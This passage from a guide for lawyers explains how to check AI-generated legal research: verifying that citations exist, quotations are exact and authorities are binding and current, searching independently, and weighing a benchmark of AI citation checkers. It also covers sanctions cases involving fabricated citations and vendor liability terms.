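Howe attributed the false quotations to AI, but the court's opinion doesn't include CoCounsel's search history, the passages it retrieved or its original draft. CoCounsel may have retrieved *Washington* and misquoted it, or it may have taken the case's name from an uploaded document without ever retrieving the case. It's also unclear what Howe changed in six hours of editing. Whatever the cause, Howe could have caught the errors by opening the two cited opinions.

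### Six checks, in order

A lawyer should check, in this order, that each authority exists, that any quotation is exact, that the passage supports the statement, that the authority binds the court in question and that it is still good law. The last check is whether the answer leaves out anything contrary. This order saves time because a case that doesn't exist needs no further checks. Howe's cases would have passed the first check but failed the checks on quotation and support.

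Software is good at checking whether a cited case exists. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup takes the user to the case at a given citation, but Hicks explains that it handles one citation at a time. If someone pastes in a longer passage, it looks up only the first citation it finds, so a successful result doesn't show whether the other citations are real. Developers can use a related service to check all the citations in a brief at once against more than 18 million in CourtListener.

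The case name in a citation has to match the volume and page number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. That volume and page are real, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. When Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, CourtListener lacked about one in ten, mostly citations in Westlaw's or Lexis' own numbering. Searching for an invented case by name can also return real decisions, because judges now name such cases when they condemn their use, so the lawyer has to open the case itself rather than rely on a decision that mentions it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the legal databases represent these nonexistent authorities.

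Software can also compare a quotation with the original word for word if it has the full text, but a lawyer has to judge whether the words left out would change the meaning. A quotation that fits the argument perfectly deserves extra suspicion. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal described in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), AI supplied quotations that stated exactly what the lawyer wanted to prove. One was supposedly from the state's highest court 26 years earlier. The judges thought the lawyer should have wondered why he hadn't found the quotations when he researched the same issue for the trial.

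Deciding whether the passage supports the statement is mainly a lawyer's job. Software can open the right page and point out a possible mismatch, but the lawyer has to work out whether the judge was actually ruling on the point. Reading the outcome first helps, and in *Washington* it would have been enough to expose the mistake.

A product can identify the court that issued an opinion and show whether the opinion is published, but a lawyer has to decide which court's law governs the question. A speaker at an American Bar Association (ABA) conference, quoted by ABA Journal, warned that AI tools might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. The two Texas cities have different state appeals courts.

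A lawyer can do much of the fifth check with a citator, but citators make mistakes too, and the lawyer has to read the decision behind any warning.

Checking for omissions is the last and hardest step, because an omitted case leaves no citation to look up. An answer can also omit arguments. Hicks cites research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Software can list the arguments in an earlier brief and mark those missing from the new one, but only a lawyer who knows the case can tell whether dropping one was sensible. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about directly adverse authority from the governing jurisdiction if the other side hasn't done so.

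### Searching outside the product

A follow-up question asking the assistant for contrary cases goes to the same index, through the same search and often with the same jurisdiction filter. If the index lacks *Jones v. Gelb*, the case will be missing from both answers. The first answer also stays in the conversation, and the model may build on it.

In the English insolvency case *Cork v Smith* (2026), the judge queried a citation submitted by a junior lawyer at the law firm Pinsent Masons. Goodman reported in the *Law Society Gazette* that the lawyer replied with a further AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The judge obtained the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders from the tool to check citations against authoritative sources.

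An independent search should start from somewhere other than the answer.

1. Turn the answer's conclusion around and search for that. If the assistant concluded that an employer must accommodate a difficult commute, search for decisions holding that it need not. Use another supplier's collection and read the results directly, without an AI summary.
2. Find the question in a treatise or in the editors' notes to the statute, and compare the leading cases there with those in the answer.
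3. Open the citator's list of later decisions for the most important case. Limit it to the governing court and read the ones that disagree with the case or distinguish it.
4. Look for briefs in similar lawsuits, where an opposing lawyer has already collected the best cases for the other side. Free Law Project's RECAP archive holds many federal ones.
5. Stop when new searches keep returning cases already on the list, and record where the search looked.

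The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of what both have missed. If one finds A relevant cases, the other finds B, and m cases appear in both, then:

estimated total = A × B ÷ m

If the assistant found 8 relevant cases and the lawyer's own search found 10, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 16 (8 × 10 ÷ 5). Together the searches found 13, so about 3 may still be missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but both tend to find the famous cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Neither search will find a case that no publisher has collected, which was true of most of the missing First Circuit appeals in McAlister's sample.

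### How well software checks citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Their benchmark has 1,300 short passages, most of them from real appeal briefs. They changed some of the citations to create five kinds of error. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 contained a mistake. They used 390 of the passages for the test.

The researchers tested five models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and keep notes, with a limit of 30 steps per passage. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, running Opus 4.8. The table shows the system that found the most errors and the one with the fewest false alarms.

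| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| *Share of warnings that were false alarms* | *59%* | *24%* |

Without searching, GPT-5 found far fewer of the errors, only 58 percent. The weakest agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, found 41 percent, and 88 percent of its warnings were false alarms.

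Page numbers were difficult partly because free copies of opinions often lack them. Gaps in CourtListener also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrongly flagged 66 percent of them. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and used other sources to confirm 40 of the rest.

About a quarter of the benchmark's citations were wrong. A careful brief would have a smaller share of wrong citations, so false alarms would make up a larger share of its warnings. If the test passages had the same mix as the whole set, Claude Code raised about 6 false alarms per 100 correct citations and GPT-5 about 40. On a brief with 50 correct citations and one bad one, Claude Code would raise roughly 3 false alarms and GPT-5 roughly 20. A lawyer can clear most of them quickly by opening the case. Treating every citation without a warning as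 checked would be more dangerous, since Claude Code would miss the bad one more than a third of the time.

The researchers didn't test a commercial checker. One with access to Westlaw's or Lexis' full collection should do better on page numbers and obscure cases. It might do worse on a real brief, though, because half of the test passages had no more than two citations and some briefs have hundreds. The benchmark also covers only the first three checks, so a checker with a perfect score could still miss that a case isn't binding, is no longer good law or is contradicted by one that the brief leaves out.

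These tools can also catch human mistakes. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten typing errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, including "Roadway Express v. Pipe", which should have been "Roadway Express v. *Piper*".

### *Lacey v. State Farm* and the count of known cases

In *Lacey*, two law firms represented a homeowner in an insurance dispute. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to outline a brief about which documents State Farm had to hand over. He sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI, and they used it to write the brief. The sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), found that about 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

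Nobody at either firm had checked the outline's research. The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief had verified the cases he found himself on Westlaw, but assumed that Ellis George had checked the others. His firm blocked legal AI tools for lawyers without specific training, but those lawyers could still receive an AI-written outline by email.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling a document dispute, asked the lawyers about two citations in their brief that he couldn't confirm. They removed those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner threw out the briefs, denied the lawyers' request for documents and ordered their firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the false cases had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up.

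ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* quotes the Ellis George lawyer's statement that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. Wilner referred only to "various AI tools" and didn't trace any error to any one of them. The invented cases could all have come from Gemini, or some could have come from a Thomson Reuters product, so it would be unfair to count *Lacey* against any of the three.

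Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI produced false material. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't be used to calculate an error rate for CoCounsel or Protégé because it doesn't show how many of each tool's answers lawyers used or how many of those were wrong. Charlotin explains that it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It can include an error only if somebody noticed it, a court addressed it in a decision and Charlotin learned of the decision. It leaves out mistakes in private advice and answers that were right.

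AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people courts caught had most often used chatbots. That could be because legal products are safer or because fewer people use them. If chatbots produced 95 percent of AI-assisted filings and 90 percent of known errors, legal products would account for 5 percent of the filings and 10 percent of the errors. Their error rate would then be about twice that of chatbots.

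New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI. Liu and colleagues found less consistent improvement when they gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of false citations fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1. Their test ended with models from late 2025, so later models may still explain the decline in cases. Cases may also be falling because the remaining errors are harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

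### Who answers for an error

The lawyer is responsible for checking an AI tool's answer, and often the firm is too. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's limits and review its work. The duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision requires managers to set rules for AI and make sure people follow them. The duty of confidentiality also applies. The opinion is only advisory, because each state enforces its own rules, but the Sixth Circuit cited it in *Farris*.

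In *Del Biaggio*, a lawyer added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The court held that relying on the paralegal's check would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding, because a lawyer must read the cases that a brief cites. The lawyer also waited more than three months to withdraw the false statements. The court fined him $1,500.

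Penalties vary widely. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she or he filed invented citations and then gave evasive answers about them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority responded to similar errors with a reminder to be careful, although one judge objected and wanted sanctions. Langham (2026) counts 97 monetary penalties and 59 disciplinary referrals among the 524 US cases in Charlotin's database for 2025.

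In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure this happens. The court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister's court papers cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, in which 18 of 45 authorities were made up. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that penalties could extend to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

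Errors have continued since then. In *Cork v Smith*, the judge criticised Pinsent Masons for failing to supervise the junior lawyer, and the firm reported itself to its regulator. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that traces the imaginary case to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore pick up an invented citation without deciding to use AI.

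None of these courts made a vendor pay. Standard terms for legal research services usually disclaim any promise that the content is accurate, and they cap the vendor's liability, often at around a year's fees. If a firm pays $40,000 a year and a wrong deadline costs its client $2 million, a cap like that would leave the firm or its insurer to cover at least $1.96 million. A buyer should read these clauses before signing and ask its insurer whether the policy covers mistakes made with AI.

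### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If a lawyer has to read everything anyway, the assistant may save little time. This objection is hard to test because no public study appears to have timed lawyers checking AI answers. The productivity gains in the randomised trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview presumably took into account any checking the students did, but some students still handed in work containing hallucinations, so they can't have checked everything.

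Whether an AI assistant saves time overall depends on how much the lawyer reads to check its work. Suppose an assistant saves four hours of searching and drafting on a memo that relies on 12 cases. Reading every opinion in full, at 30 minutes each, would take six hours, two more than the assistant saved. If only three of the cases decide the question, the lawyer could read those in full and spend eight minutes on the relevant part of each of the other nine. That would take 2 hours and 42 minutes, so the assistant would still save more than an hour.

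The objection also involves some double counting. A lawyer researching without AI would have read the three main cases too, so using the assistant doesn't add that reading time unless the four hours excluded it.

Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may need to do less with a legal product they know well. A list of ideas for a colleague needs little checking, but a filing needs much more. The lawyer has a duty to read every case they cite, so citing fewer cases may be the best way to save time on a brief.

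Checking only a random sample of citations is unreliable. In *Lacey*, 9 of the 27 citations were bad, so a random check of three would have found at least one bad citation 72 percent of the time. If only one had been bad, the same check would have found it 11 percent of the time. If a sample does turn up an error, the lawyer should check every other citation too, which the lawyers in *Lacey* failed to do after Wilner's first email. Checking all 27 at 20 minutes each would have taken nine hours. At $500 an hour, that would have cost $4,500, about a seventh of what the firms had to pay.

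Advice that never reaches a court can need as much care. Alex Smith of iManage told Goodman that opponents tend to catch AI errors in litigation, but a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until something goes wrong and the parties have to rely on the wording.
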